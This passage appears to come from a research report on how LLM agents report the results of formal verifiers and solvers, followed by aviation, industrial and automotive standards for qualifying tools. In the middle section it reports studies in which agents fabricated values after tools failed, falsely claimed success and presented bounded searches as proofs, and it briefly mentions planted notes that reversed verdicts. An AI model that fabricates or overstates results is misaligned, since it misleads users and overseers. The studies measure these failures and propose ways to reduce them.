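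A monitor can check the agent's answer against the tool's verdict only when the verdict determines the answer, as it does for "Does the controller meet the rule?" The verdict alone can't settle "Is the plant ready to start?", because a plant can meet the rule and still have a leaking pipe, so the monitor has no correct answer to compare with the agent's. A warning may still make errors less common, but it cannot rule them out.

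The language model can also contradict the computed line in the explanation it writes around that line. One way to limit this is to give the model less to write. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a system for statistical reports in which a program writes all the numerical findings and the language model adds only short connecting passages. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) goes further and uses fixed rules to translate whole formal statements and proofs into ordinary mathematical language.

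### Timeouts and missing results

Huang and Deng's model leaves out timeouts and "unknown" results, which do not show whether a property holds or fails. *LLM2Cert* handles these cases separately, passing them to an agent that tries to prove the same statement in Lean. *FOL-Proof* (2026), a system that checks translations into logic, has separate status codes for translations that fail the check, cases it cannot decide and technical faults.

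Agents are much more likely to report a failure honestly if the tool clearly signals it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that it could answer only by looking up a value, such as an account balance, and made every lookup fail. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for not providing one.

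When the tool reported a timeout as an error, at most 1.2% of answers were dishonest under any prompt in the breakdown by failure type. Under the main prompt, 8.1% of answers were dishonest when the tool returned "ok" with an empty result, and 45.3% were when it returned "ok" with the value blacked out. A program that runs a verifier could cause the same problem by returning "ok" and an empty list of violations after a timeout.

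Telling the model to declare the lookup "OK" or "FAILED" before answering reduced the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. A missing declaration was also a useful warning sign, because almost half of the answers without one contained a made-up or unusable value, while nearly all answers marked "FAILED" were honest.

Some models report success even when they can see that a tool call failed. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a failed tool call and asked for a report. Without special instructions, 22.8% of the 1,200 responses falsely claimed that the action had succeeded. Telling the models to be open about failures lowered this rate to 9.3%, and requiring a format with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action lowered it to 0.8%.

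Most of these false claims came from tasks in which the user demanded a definite choice or asked the agent to hide the failure. Among the three models tested first, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the false-claim rate without special instructions was 85% when the prompt forced a choice and near zero when it was neutral or only urgent. Each kind of prompt came with different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. The benchmark contains only failures, so it cannot show whether the required format makes agents doubt good results.

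Both studies suggest how to ask for a solver's result, though neither used a solver. A form that offers only "safe" and "unsafe" forces a choice between them even when the solver times out, so it should also offer "undecided".

Misreporting also happens outside experiments. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies 679 user reports of agent failures, 10.3% of its collection, as cases where the agent misrepresented what it had done. People who post complaints are not a random sample of users, so 10.3% is not the rate at which agents misreport their work.

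### Bounded searches reported as proofs

Suppose a fault in the plant's controller opens the valve at the wrong time, but only after 60 steps. A model checker that searches 50 steps will find no violation. An agent that tells the user "the controller is safe" instead of "no violation within 50 steps" misreports this result.

Some tools can show that a result holds beyond the bound. According to *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026), the verifier ESBMC adds a check to each loop that no run continues past the bound. If all these checks pass, the result covers every run of the program. Otherwise, it holds only up to the bound. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) instead uses k-induction, which proves that the property holds at the start and carries over from each stretch of steps to the next. To match the tool's result, the agent's answer has to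 make clear whether that result covers every run or only holds up to the bound.

Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, ran into this limit when they planted faults in a real memory controller design to test their checks. Some faults changed the controller's timing but caused no visible failure within the steps searched.

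The closest test of how agents report such limits is *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026), which studied a research assistant for a historical archive. One of the assistant's tools searched only the first million characters of a text, but when it found nothing, its output described the search as complete. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro overstated the result in all 120 of their answers. When the output gave the limit and told the agent not to claim that the word was absent, the models overstated the result in 9 of 120 answers. Jeffries did not test the two changes separately, and chose cases where the limit was known to matter.

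In these cases, the agents reported the tool's message accurately, but the message misrepresented the search. Language models that checked the answers against the same message could not detect the error. Three language models each judged the same 30 false answers, which covered three kinds of missing information. All three accepted every answer when the tool's message had its original wording and none when it had the improved wording. A monitor for a model checker would therefore need the actual search bound from the tool, as well as the message the agent saw.

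Clearer wording barely reduced one kind of error. Agents that needed the number of a scanned page gave the document's number instead in all 120 cases, and labelling the number reduced this only to 113 of 120. An agent that handles many proofs might similarly attach a certificate to the wrong property, so a program should keep track of which certificate belongs to which formula.

### Assumptions left out of the report

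Even a proof that covers every step can depend on conditions the user needs to know. *AutoSOUP* (2026) describes three choices behind a typical memory-safety check: which part of the program to verify, how many times to unroll its loops, and what to assume about the code outside that part. If the agent reports only that "the program is memory-safe", the user cannot tell whether the result covers their intended use of the program.

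The same problem can affect much larger projects. According to *ProofStudio* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash, under stated assumptions about execution and stated limits on the inputs. A summary that left out those limits could lead a developer to rely on the proofs for inputs they do not cover.

A mathematical claim can become stronger as people retell it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish the proposition checked in Lean, the theorem in the published paper and the achievement described in the announcement. One of the results they examined disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, a claim about infinite groups, with an infinite family of counterexamples. Another researcher independently found a single pair of groups that also disproves it.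 That confirms that the conjecture is false but not that the infinite family exists, so calling the whole result "independently confirmed" would overstate what was confirmed.

*AIProver* (2026) notes that when language models turn formal statements into prose, they mostly err by omitting something or changing the meaning. A reviewer can look for both errors by comparing the two versions, which is easier than working out what an informal request left unsaid. *SWE-Proof* (2026) gives an example of more complete reporting. It uses proofs to support claims that a software fix works, and it states that these claims also depend on the axioms being sound and on the verified code matching the code that runs.

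### When "infeasible" becomes "impossible"

An optimiser may return "infeasible" for a model even though the real task is possible. Suppose the workshop from the earlier example can make four batches and has promised a customer two, but the agent enters the promise as 20. The optimiser correctly returns "infeasible", and the agent tells the manager that the order cannot be filled.

The status alone cannot reveal this mistake. *ORGEval* (2025) gives an example in which a correct model is infeasible because the task is impossible with the available data, and an incorrect model is infeasible because its constraints are wrong. It would be more accurate for the agent to report that no plan meets the constraints as entered and to list the ones that conflict, so that the manager could spot the 20.

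Agents can also make the opposite mistake and treat an impossible task as an error in the optimisation model. *ORPilot* (2026), an agent that builds such models, asks the language model to revise its work when the result is "infeasible". Its developers acknowledge that this is counterproductive when the user's requirements conflict, because the agent should then tell the user and stop. They propose a classifier to distinguish conflicting requirements from modelling errors before any retry.

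### Checking the agent's explanation

When a property fails, the user usually wants to know why, and a program cannot compute the reason from the verdict alone. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explain eight counterexamples from hardware designs. With the first prompt, three explanations were fully faithful. The model always named the right signals, but it sometimes gave the step at which they first went wrong instead of the step at which the property failed, or described the cause too broadly. A better prompt, which supplied the failing step, raised the number of fully faithful explanations to at least six. The other two needed hints written for those cases.

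Another test is whether an explanation contains enough correct information to rebuild the certificate. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, had one model explain a certificate and another reconstruct it from the explanation, and then used a program to compare the two versions. The best of 16 pairings of general-purpose language models scored 76.1% for soundness, meaning that the reconstruction added nothing absent from the original. A small system trained for the task scored 90.0%. Some failures may come from the reconstruction rather than the explanation. An explanation can count as sound while leaving out part of the certificate, so this score does not rule out missing assumptions.

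In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025), Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues used program analysis to check an agent's reasoning about code. They asked an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro whether two pieces of code were equivalent. They then called the language model again to turn the relevant code into formal facts, such as where each variable gets its value and which conditions control each line. The analysis tool Soufflé applied fixed rules to decide whether those facts established equivalence.

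The agent was wrong on 8 of 20 questions, and the analysis caught 6 of those errors. In all 6, the agent had declared different programs equivalent. In one case, it assumed that the functions "has_value" and "IsEmpty" always give opposite answers, which was false for that code. The analysis treats functions with different names as different unless there is evidence that they match.

The agent called 12 pairs equivalent and was right about six. The analysis rejected all six wrong claims, but its caution also led it to reject three correct ones, including one where a programmer had replaced a "switch" statement with an equivalent series of "if" statements. It approved the other three. A checker that rejected every claim of equivalence would have caught the same six errors, so the analysis's approvals are more informative than its rejections. Sistla and colleagues had chosen 15 of the 20 questions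 because the analysis could handle them, and all of the analysis's mistakes were on the other five.

They also tested explanations of 20 bugs in which a program uses a variable before giving it a value. An agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash explained each bug five times, and human reviewers judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The analysis confirmed 36 of these, covering 13 of the 20 bugs.

Even a confirmed explanation can be wrong about the code, because a language model writes the facts that the analysis relies on. If the model records that a value reaches a line when it doesn't, the analysis will be logically valid but based on a false premise. Sistla and colleagues did not check the facts against the code. They suggest that future systems could use compilers or other analysis tools to establish what the code does.

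## How do aviation and industrial standards decide which tools may be trusted?

A compiler bug can put an error into an aircraft's flight computer, and a buggy verifier can miss an error that is already there. Safety standards therefore set out when a team may accept a tool's output without checking it, and how much evidence the team needs first. Both depend on what the team uses the tool for and what could happen if the tool is wrong, so the same verifier can need very different evidence on two projects.

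### The rule for aircraft software

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011 with DO-330, a companion document on tools. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts them as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets US airworthiness rules; neither is law. The European regulator's guidance closely matches the FAA's.

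DO-178C assigns software a level based on the harm its failure could cause. According to *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), a failure could be catastrophic at level A, cause serious injuries at level B, significantly reduce safety margins at level C, and annoy the crew at level D. At level E it has no effect on safety. A team writing level A software must meet 71 objectives, such as showing that the source code complies with the detailed requirements.

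Teams often use tools to meet these objectives. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a clarification from an industry user group rather than official guidance, explains when they must qualify a tool. Two conditions have to hold:

- The tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires.
- Nobody verifies the tool's output.

Many tools on a typical project therefore need no qualification. A team usually doesn't qualify its compiler, for example, because it tests the compiled program.

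The second condition is harder to avoid with a tool that looks for errors. An engineer can review code that a tool writes, but there is little to review when a verifier returns "proved". The team then has to confirm by other means that the property holds, which largely defeats the purpose of using the verifier.

Checking a tool's output also saves less work than qualifying the tool. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) compares the two approaches for a program that generates source code from design diagrams. A team that qualifies the generator may be able to skip some later tests of the code, while a team that instead checks the output of an unqualified generator must still run all of those tests.

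According to Cofer, qualification should ensure that a tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. A verifier may replace an engineer's review, which can also miss errors.

### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C has three criteria for how a tool's error could affect the aircraft's software:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the software, so the tool could insert an error. An example is a generator that turns diagrams into source code.
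- **Criterion 2:** the tool could miss an error, and the team also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other activity. Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, gives the example of a tool for testing design models. If the team also has a qualified code generator, it may test the model and do less checking of the generated code.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the team uses its result only for the check that the tool performs. In *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, Pothon (2013) gives the example of a program that checks whether source code follows the project's coding standard.

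The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Criterion | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: could miss an error and replaces other activities | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

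Suppose the valve and pump from the earlier example are part of an aircraft's fuel system, and their controller is level A software. The team uses a verifier to check the code against the engineer's rule. If the proof replaces only the manual check of that rule, the verifier needs TQL-5. If the team also drops some tests of the controller because of the proof, the same verifier needs TQL-4. A program that generates the controller's code from a diagram needs TQL-1, unless the team verifies the code.

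Criterion 2 has a stricter level because DO-178C requires several kinds of checks, so that one can catch what another misses. If a team drops one check because of a tool's result, it also loses a chance to catch the tool's mistakes. A team that lacks the evidence for TQL-4 can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and keep the other checks. Pothon suggests then recording what those checks find. If they never find an error, that record can help justify TQL-4 later.

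According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a tool at the strictest level, TQL-1, has to meet 76 objectives, a TQL-5 tool has to meet only 14, and most tools are TQL-5. Few teams attempt the strictest levels. Under the previous version of the standard, Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues (2007), in *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems*, found only a short list of qualified tools whose output became part of an aircraft's software. Companies told the researchers that qualifying such a tool was technically difficult and hard to justify commercially. Cofer still described qualifying one as difficult in 2015.

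### What a team has to show

Most of the work at TQL-5 concerns how the team will use the tool. Pothon describes the main steps:

1. **Plan:** the team records why the tool needs qualification and at which level.
2. **Requirements:** the team writes the tool operational requirements, which describe what it needs the tool to do. They can leave out functions that the team won't use.
3. **Environment:** the team defines the environment in which it will use the tool, such as the workstation and operating system, and installs the tool there.
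4. **Verification:** tests show that the tool meets its operational requirements.
5. **Validation:** the team reviews whether those requirements cover everything it wants to use the tool for, and runs the tool to confirm that it meets the project's needs.

Verification and validation can give different results. Suppose the operational requirements say that a verifier must find every access to memory that a program doesn't own. The verifier could pass every test of that requirement and still fail validation if the team also planned to rely on it to find divisions by zero.

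The team must also put the tool under configuration control, which means identifying and archiving the exact version it used. Quality assurance staff check that the team followed its plans. Someone must review the tool's known bugs and decide whether any affect the project.

TQL-5 requires no information about how the tool's makers built it, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software calls it a "full black box approach". TQL-4 also requires a description of everything the tool does, more detail about its internal design, and evidence that the tool meets this fuller description. According to Cofer, a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 has to meet essentially the same objectives as safety-critical software.

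For tools based on mathematical proof, a supplement called DO-333 also requires the underlying method to be sound. Cofer notes that this requirement applies to the method rather than to the program that implements it, and that the usual evidence is peer-reviewed papers. Researchers in formal methods tend to assume the standard for verification tools is much higher than it is.

A qualified verifier can therefore still contain a soundness bug like the ones Philipp found in Z3. Tests based on operational requirements would find such a bug only if they used the affected feature in a way that triggered it. A proof of the tool's code or a certificate for each answer can be stronger evidence that a verdict is right. Unlike a proof of the code, qualification also provides evidence that the tool suits the job and that the team has installed the right version.

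Qualification doesn't show that the tool received the right problem, either. Pothon explains that qualifying a code generator gives confidence that "what is in the model is in the code", but that the team has to check the model separately.

### When a team has to qualify a tool again

A tool is qualified only for the specific system named in the project's plan. A team can reuse most of the evidence on another project, but only under certain conditions. Pothon describes how DO-330 handles three situations:

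- **Nothing has changed.** The team can reuse the evidence if the tool's version, operational requirements and environment are all the same, and the new project needs the same TQL or a less strict one.
- **The environment has changed**, for example because the team has upgraded its workstations. The team has to analyse the effects and may have to repeat some of its own tests, but it may not need anything from the tool's makers.
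- **The tool has changed.** The team has to analyse the changes to find out which parts of the verification it must repeat.

Even a bug fix counts as a change to the tool. Before installing a newer version of Z3 that fixed the bugs Philipp found, a team with a qualified version would have to analyse how the update affected the evidence. Until then, it could keep the old version and avoid the faulty features.

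A new use can require more evidence even if the tool stays the same. Under the FAA's rule for older projects that want to claim compliance with DO-178C, a team must requalify a verification tool under DO-330 if it qualified the tool under the previous standard and now needs TQL-4. A tool can need TQL-4 at levels A and B when the team uses its results to drop other activities.

### Industrial control systems

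IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. Its safety integrity levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. EL-Sayed's *IEC 61508* (2024) explains the three classes that the standard's 2010 edition uses for support tools.

| Class | Possible effect of an error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | None on the running code, because the tool's output doesn't contribute to it | Text editor, requirements tool that doesn't generate code |
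| T2 | The tool could miss an error but not create one in the running code | Static analyser, test coverage tool |
| T3 | The tool could create an error in the running code | Optimising compiler |

A verifier that only checks code would be in T2. For tools in T2 and T3, the team has to assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. T3 tools also need evidence that they conform to their specification or documentation.

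CASS (2023), a template for assessors who check compliance with IEC 61508, lists ways to reduce the risk from a faulty tool. A team can avoid features with known bugs, check the tool's output or use a different tool for the same job. Under the template, the team also has to qualify each new version of a tool. It can reuse earlier evidence if the new version works with the team's other tools and is unlikely to contain new faults, but CASS warns that teams can't assume this for a complex tool such as a compiler. CASS suggests rebuilding an earlier version of the application with the new compiler, running the same tests on both builds and comparing the results.

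EL-Sayed criticises the 2010 edition for classifying tools by description, without analysing what their errors could do. A requirements tool is in T1 and needs no qualification. But if the tool loses a safety requirement, the programmers may never implement that requirement, and the testers may never notice that it is missing. EL-Sayed also points out that the edition doesn't vary its qualification requirements for T2 and T3 tools by SIL.

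A draft of the third edition addresses both points. It sets a required level of confidence in a tool, from 1 to 4, based on the tool's effect on safety and the chance that someone will catch its errors. In the version that EL-Sayed describes, a code generator for the most critical uses needs level 4 if nothing else would catch its errors, level 3 if checks on data derived from its output would catch them, and level 1 if checks on its own input or output would. For a tool that only looks for errors, the corresponding levels are 3, 2 and 1. The International Electrotechnical Commission registered the final text for formal approval in June 2026, and details may have changed since EL-Sayed's description.

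### Cars and trains

ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, combines the possible effect of a tool's error, called tool impact (TI), with the chance of catching it, called tool error detection (TD). A tool is TI1 if the team can argue that its malfunction could neither introduce a safety-related error nor leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*, a tool is TD1 if the team has high confidence that it will prevent or detect a malfunction, TD2 if the team has medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise.

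Together, these give the tool confidence level (TCL).

| | TD1: errors very likely caught | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible effect | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: possible effect | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The numbering can be confusing. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification, whereas TQL-1 in aviation is the most demanding level.

Suppose the valve controller is part of a car, and a verifier checks its code. The verifier could miss a violation, so it is TI2. If later tests would almost certainly reveal that violation, the verifier is TD1 and needs no qualification. If the team drops those tests and nothing else would catch the violation, the verifier becomes TD3, which makes it TCL3. As in aviation, a team that relies on a tool's result in place of other checks needs more evidence about the tool.

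ISO 26262 gives a team four ways to qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3. The team can rely on a record of successful use, evaluate how the makers developed the tool, validate the tool with tests, or choose a tool whose makers followed a safety standard. Siemens, which sells electronics design tools, notes that each method's suitability depends on the vehicle system's safety level.

European railways use EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), which combines two earlier standards, EN 50128 for signalling and control software and EN 50657 for software on trains. It covers support tools as well as the railway software itself, and groups the tools into classes with different requirements. MathWorks' *Railway Systems* lists five integrity levels, from Basic Integrity to SIL 4, and states that the standard requires teams to classify and qualify their tools.

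### Where the standards agree and differ

All these standards first classify a tool and then require evidence that matches the classification. They also distinguish tools that could introduce an error from tools that could only miss one, although ISO 26262 puts both kinds in TI2. They differ mainly in how they treat other checks, the importance of the system and outside certificates.

| | Aviation | IEC 61508 (2010 edition) | ISO 26262 |
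|---|---|---|---|
| If the team checks the tool's output | No qualification needed | The class stays the same, but the check reduces the risk | No qualification needed if the check is very likely to catch errors |
| If the system is more critical | Often a stricter TQL | Little guidance on how tool requirements change | Different methods of qualification |
| If the tool has an outside certificate | Can support the evidence, but the project still needs approval | Accepted as evidence about the tool | Accepted as evidence, but the team must still assess its own use |

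Because of the first difference, a compiler is in the strictest class, T3, under IEC 61508, but an aviation team that tests the compiled program usually doesn't have to qualify the compiler. The Forum for Aeronautical Software also points out that "qualification" in aviation means approval to use a tool for a specific system, while in IEC 61508 it means a level of quality that a tool must reach before anyone uses it.

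Tool certificates from outside bodies are common in industry and the car sector. Under CASS, a tool should have either a certificate for use in safety development or a reliable record of past use. One certificate can cover several standards. According to Verifysoft's *EN 50657 Railway Applications*, the German testing company TÜV SÜD has certified a test coverage tool, Testwell CTC++, for any safety level under IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and EN 50128. The certificate also covers medical software, but EN 50716 has replaced the rail standard it names, EN 50128.

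Such a certificate doesn't determine how a particular team will use the tool. Siemens stresses that the TCL depends on the tool's role in the project as well as on the tool itself. EL-Sayed likewise holds the developers who use the tool responsible for qualifying it, although the vendor can help by providing a certificate or an evidence package.

Aviation is stricter about this. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification* explains that authorities qualify tools project by project, so the company developing the software has to show that each tool is suitable. Vendors sell qualification kits containing test results and other evidence, but Rapita Systems, one of those vendors, warns that a kit generally doesn't cover every feature of a tool. A team that uses a feature outside the kit has to produce the missing evidence itself.

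### When the tool is part of the system

Tool qualification covers programs that help people build or check a system, not programs that the system uses while it operates. The FAA's guidance applies DO-178C to software that will be installed on an aircraft. IEC 61508 has separate requirements for software in a safety system and for "off-line" support tools, which cannot directly affect the system while it runs.

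An agent could call the same solver as a support tool or as part of the safety system. While an engineer is developing the plant's valve controller, an agent might send the controller's code and the valve rule to a verifier that uses the solver. The verifier and its solver are then support tools. Once the plant is running, an agent might read the sensors, write a formula and use the solver to check whether the valve may open. If the controller acts on the result, both the agent and the solver are part of the safety system and have to meet the rules for its software.

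Pothon explains that an error in software on the aircraft can affect safety directly, while an error in a code generator can do so only if the generated code behaves differently from the design and every later check misses the difference. If the generator crashes, there is no code to install. If it produces code that breaks the rules of the programming language, the compiler rejects it.

If a solver times out during development, the engineer loses some time and can try again, but if it times out while the plant is running, the controller still has to set the valve without the solver's result. The CASS template therefore checks for requirements on response time, worst-case running time, and values that are invalid or arrive late. It also requires the software to monitor itself and to reach or maintain a safe state when something fails.

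Having already qualified the solver as a tool would provide little of this evidence. In aviation, a TQL-5 tool has to meet 14 objectives, none of which requires information about how its makers built it, while level A software has to meet 71 objectives that cover its design, code and testing.

IEC 61508 allows teams to use existing software in a safety system, but the evidence it requires can be hard to obtain. One option is to assess the software after it has been written, in which case CASS requires documented reviews and tests of all parts of the code. For Z3, that would mean reviewing and testing more than half a million lines.

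The other option is to show that the software has already run for long enough without failing. EL-Sayed gives the calculation, which assumes that failures occur at a constant average rate. If the average time between failures is T, the chance of seeing at least one failure in a time t is

1 − e^(−t/T)

To show with 95% confidence that T is at least a million hours, this chance has to be 0.95 when T is exactly a million hours, which gives t ≈ 3 million hours without a failure. One copy running continuously would need more than 340 years to reach that total, and a thousand copies would need about four months. CASS also requires that the earlier use resemble the planned use, so hours spent on scheduling problems would be weak evidence for a solver that controls a valve. Combining hours from several versions needs its own justification.

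An agent may have no safety function, for example if it only answers operators' questions about the valve. IEC 61508 still requires the team to treat all the software in the system as safety-related unless the team can show that failures in the software without a safety function cannot affect the safety functions. Separating the agent's program from the controller may not be enough to show this, because an operator could open the valve in response to something the agent wrote.

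Sometimes an agent finishes its work before a system starts but still affects how the system runs. Suppose an agent uses an optimiser to calculate a table of valve timings, which engineers then load into an aircraft's fuel controller. The agent and the optimiser don't run on the aircraft, so the rules for tools apply. But the table becomes part of the aircraft's software, which puts the program that produced it under criterion 1. The team would have to verify the table independently or qualify that program, at TQL-1 if the controller is level A.

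Rail standards are starting to make the same distinction for AI. A planned amendment to EN 50716, described in EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), would clarify that the standard's table of software architecture techniques, which includes AI and machine learning, is mainly for safety-related functions and doesn't strictly apply to support tools. It would also add guidance on AI in support tools, without changing the standard's basic technical requirements.

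## Could a language model be qualified as a tool?

The criteria in the previous section apply to any program whose unchecked output a team relies on, including a language model, but producing the evidence they require is hard. Aviation practitioners currently treat language models as unqualified tools and have people check their output. The standards that might change this are still drafts.

### How the classification depends on the use

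Suppose again that the valve controller is level A aircraft software. An agent turns the engineer's English rule into a formula, sends it to a verifier and reports the verdict. Under DO-178C, the agent's classification depends on how the team uses the agent's output.

An agent that drafts formulas needs no qualification if an engineer compares every formula with the requirement and reads the verifier's own output. But the check has to be complete. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example of a generated test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test compares the function's result with what the same function returns, so it can never fail. A reviewer who confirmed only that the test ran and passed would miss this.

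If an agent translates a requirement into a formula and nobody compares the two, a wrong formula can make the verifier miss an error. Criterion 3 then applies, provided the proof replaces only the manual check of that requirement. The classification is less clear if programmers or a code generator then build the controller from the agent's specification. Criterion 1 concerns output that becomes part of the software, and a specification isn't code. But a mistranslation would carry over into the aircraft's software, and checking the code against the specification would not reveal it, so criterion 1 is the cautious choice.

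Criterion 2 applies if the agent concludes from a proof that the team can skip some tests of the valve, and the team then skips them.

| Agent's task | Criterion | Level A software | Level C software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a formula that an engineer fully checks | none | no qualification | no qualification |
| Writes an unchecked formula for a proof that replaces one review | 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
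| Writes an unchecked specification from which others build the code | 1, on a cautious reading | TQL-1 | TQL-3 |
| Decides that a proof makes other tests unnecessary | 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |

The car standard, ISO 26262, gives a similar result. The drafting agent would be at TCL1, which needs no qualification, if the engineer's check is very likely to catch its errors. The other agents would be at TCL3 if nothing else would catch their errors. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is more lenient, because an agent that only writes requirements resembles the requirements tools in the standard's lowest class, T1. EL-Sayed's criticism of that class applies here too.

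In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify engineering uses of language models by the model's autonomy, the impact of its output and how easily people can observe that output. The last factor matters for specifications because reviewers easily overlook a missing condition.

TQL-5 treats the tool as a black box. A team would have to write operational requirements for the agent and show that the agent meets them, but would not have to explain the model's training data or its billions of parameters.

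### Stating what the agent should do

The team can list the rules for a program that checks a coding standard, but the obvious requirement for the agent is that each formula means what the engineer meant. Nobody can test this without already knowing what that was.

The team could give the agent complete requirements by narrowing the task. It could accept only sentences of the form "A may happen while B happens only in mode C", take A, B and C from fixed lists, and define the correct formula for each combination. But a small conventional parser could do the same job and would be much easier to qualify. A language model is useful because it can handle sentences the team did not anticipate, and nobody can write complete requirements for those, even in principle. Experts can agree on the right formulas for a sample of sentences, but that gives a measured error rate rather than a full statement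 of correct behaviour.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is considering a partial substitute that would apply to AI in general. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's proposed guidance, developers would describe precisely the conditions the AI is built to handle and show that it operates within them. For the agent, these could include the subject, vocabulary and length of the requirements. The valve rule would fall within any sensible set of such conditions, but the agent could still misread it.

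### Output that varies

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it can produce different formulas from the same requirement. Charrier (2026) argues in *AI-Based Tooling* that AI results fit poorly with qualification because they are approximate and not deterministic.

A team can remove most of the variation by making the model always choose the most probable next token. Small differences may remain because computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order in which the hardware adds them. Fixing the hardware, the software and the way the computer groups requests removes these differences. The team should also limit the solver by steps rather than seconds, because a busy computer could otherwise cause a timeout and make the agent retry.

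This makes tests repeatable, but the formulas can still be wrong. An agent that misreads "only in maintenance mode" will misread it every time, and a slightly different wording may still produce a different formula. Charrier's point about approximation therefore still applies when the output no longer varies.

### Models that change

A company that offers a model online can update or retire it without notice, leaving the team with evidence about a tool that no longer exists. A team can avoid this by downloading and archiving the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the maker doesn't release the weights, the team needs a contract that keeps one version available for as long as the project needs it.

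The agent also includes its instructions and the programs that connect it to the verifier, so editing one line of the instructions changes the tool. DO-330 lets a team analyse a change and repeat only the affected tests. In a conventional program, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects, but new weights or a new instruction could alter any of the agent's outputs, so the team would probably have to repeat every test. That would be expensive, but qualification would still be possible in principle.

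### Inputs without limit

A compiler also accepts an unlimited number of programs, but its input language has a finite grammar and the same code handles every "if" statement, so testing each construct provides evidence about untested programs. There is no comparable argument for a language model. Ten correct translations of sentences containing "unless" are weak evidence that the eleventh will be correct. The model's input may also contain planted text, like the notes that made models reverse verdicts in Huang and Deng's experiments.

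If the input language is narrow enough, the team can test every possible sentence. For example, a sentence with three blanks, each filled with a different signal from a list of 20, has 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible versions. If the agent's weights are fixed and its output is repeatable, testing each version once shows how the agent will translate it. But the team could then store the 6,840 formulas in a table and use the table instead of the agent.

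Engineers have used exhaustive comparison to check a neural network that replaces an existing table. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Formal verification can show that the network's output matches a look-up table for every possible input. The guarantee still depends on the assumptions behind the table, such as perfect sensors. For requirements written in ordinary English, there is no table to compare with.

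### What 30,000 correct translations would show

If the team can't specify the correct output in advance, it could try to measure how often the agent is wrong. Suppose it wants to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 formulas are unfaithful. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5% when p is 1 in 10,000:

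0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 29,956

The calculation is essentially the one that IEC 61508 uses for hours of operation without a failure. The team needs more cases if the agent makes any errors, about 47,400 for one error and about 63,000 for two.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

DO-178C sets no such target for tools. Cofer's principle is that a tool should match the process it replaces, so the agent would be compared with the engineers who now write the formulas. If they get 5% wrong, 59 error-free cases would show that the agent does better. One reason to require more is that an engineer's mistake usually affects one project, while a widely used agent can make the same mistake on many.

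An error rate of 0.01% is also far below what researchers have measured. In the audit of the CLEVER benchmark, the best agent wrote valid specifications for 98% of short programming problems. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time has about a 0.2% chance of completing even 300 independent cases without an error.

Someone would have to judge every formula. At ten minutes each, 30,000 formulas would take 5,000 hours. Reviewers also miss errors, and if they miss half of them, finding none in 30,000 formulas rules out only error rates above 2 in 10,000. To find out how often a result of "proved" rests on an unfaithful formula, the team would need 30,000 results that the verifier accepted. At the 36% acceptance rate in the earlier illustration, that would take about 83,000 questions.

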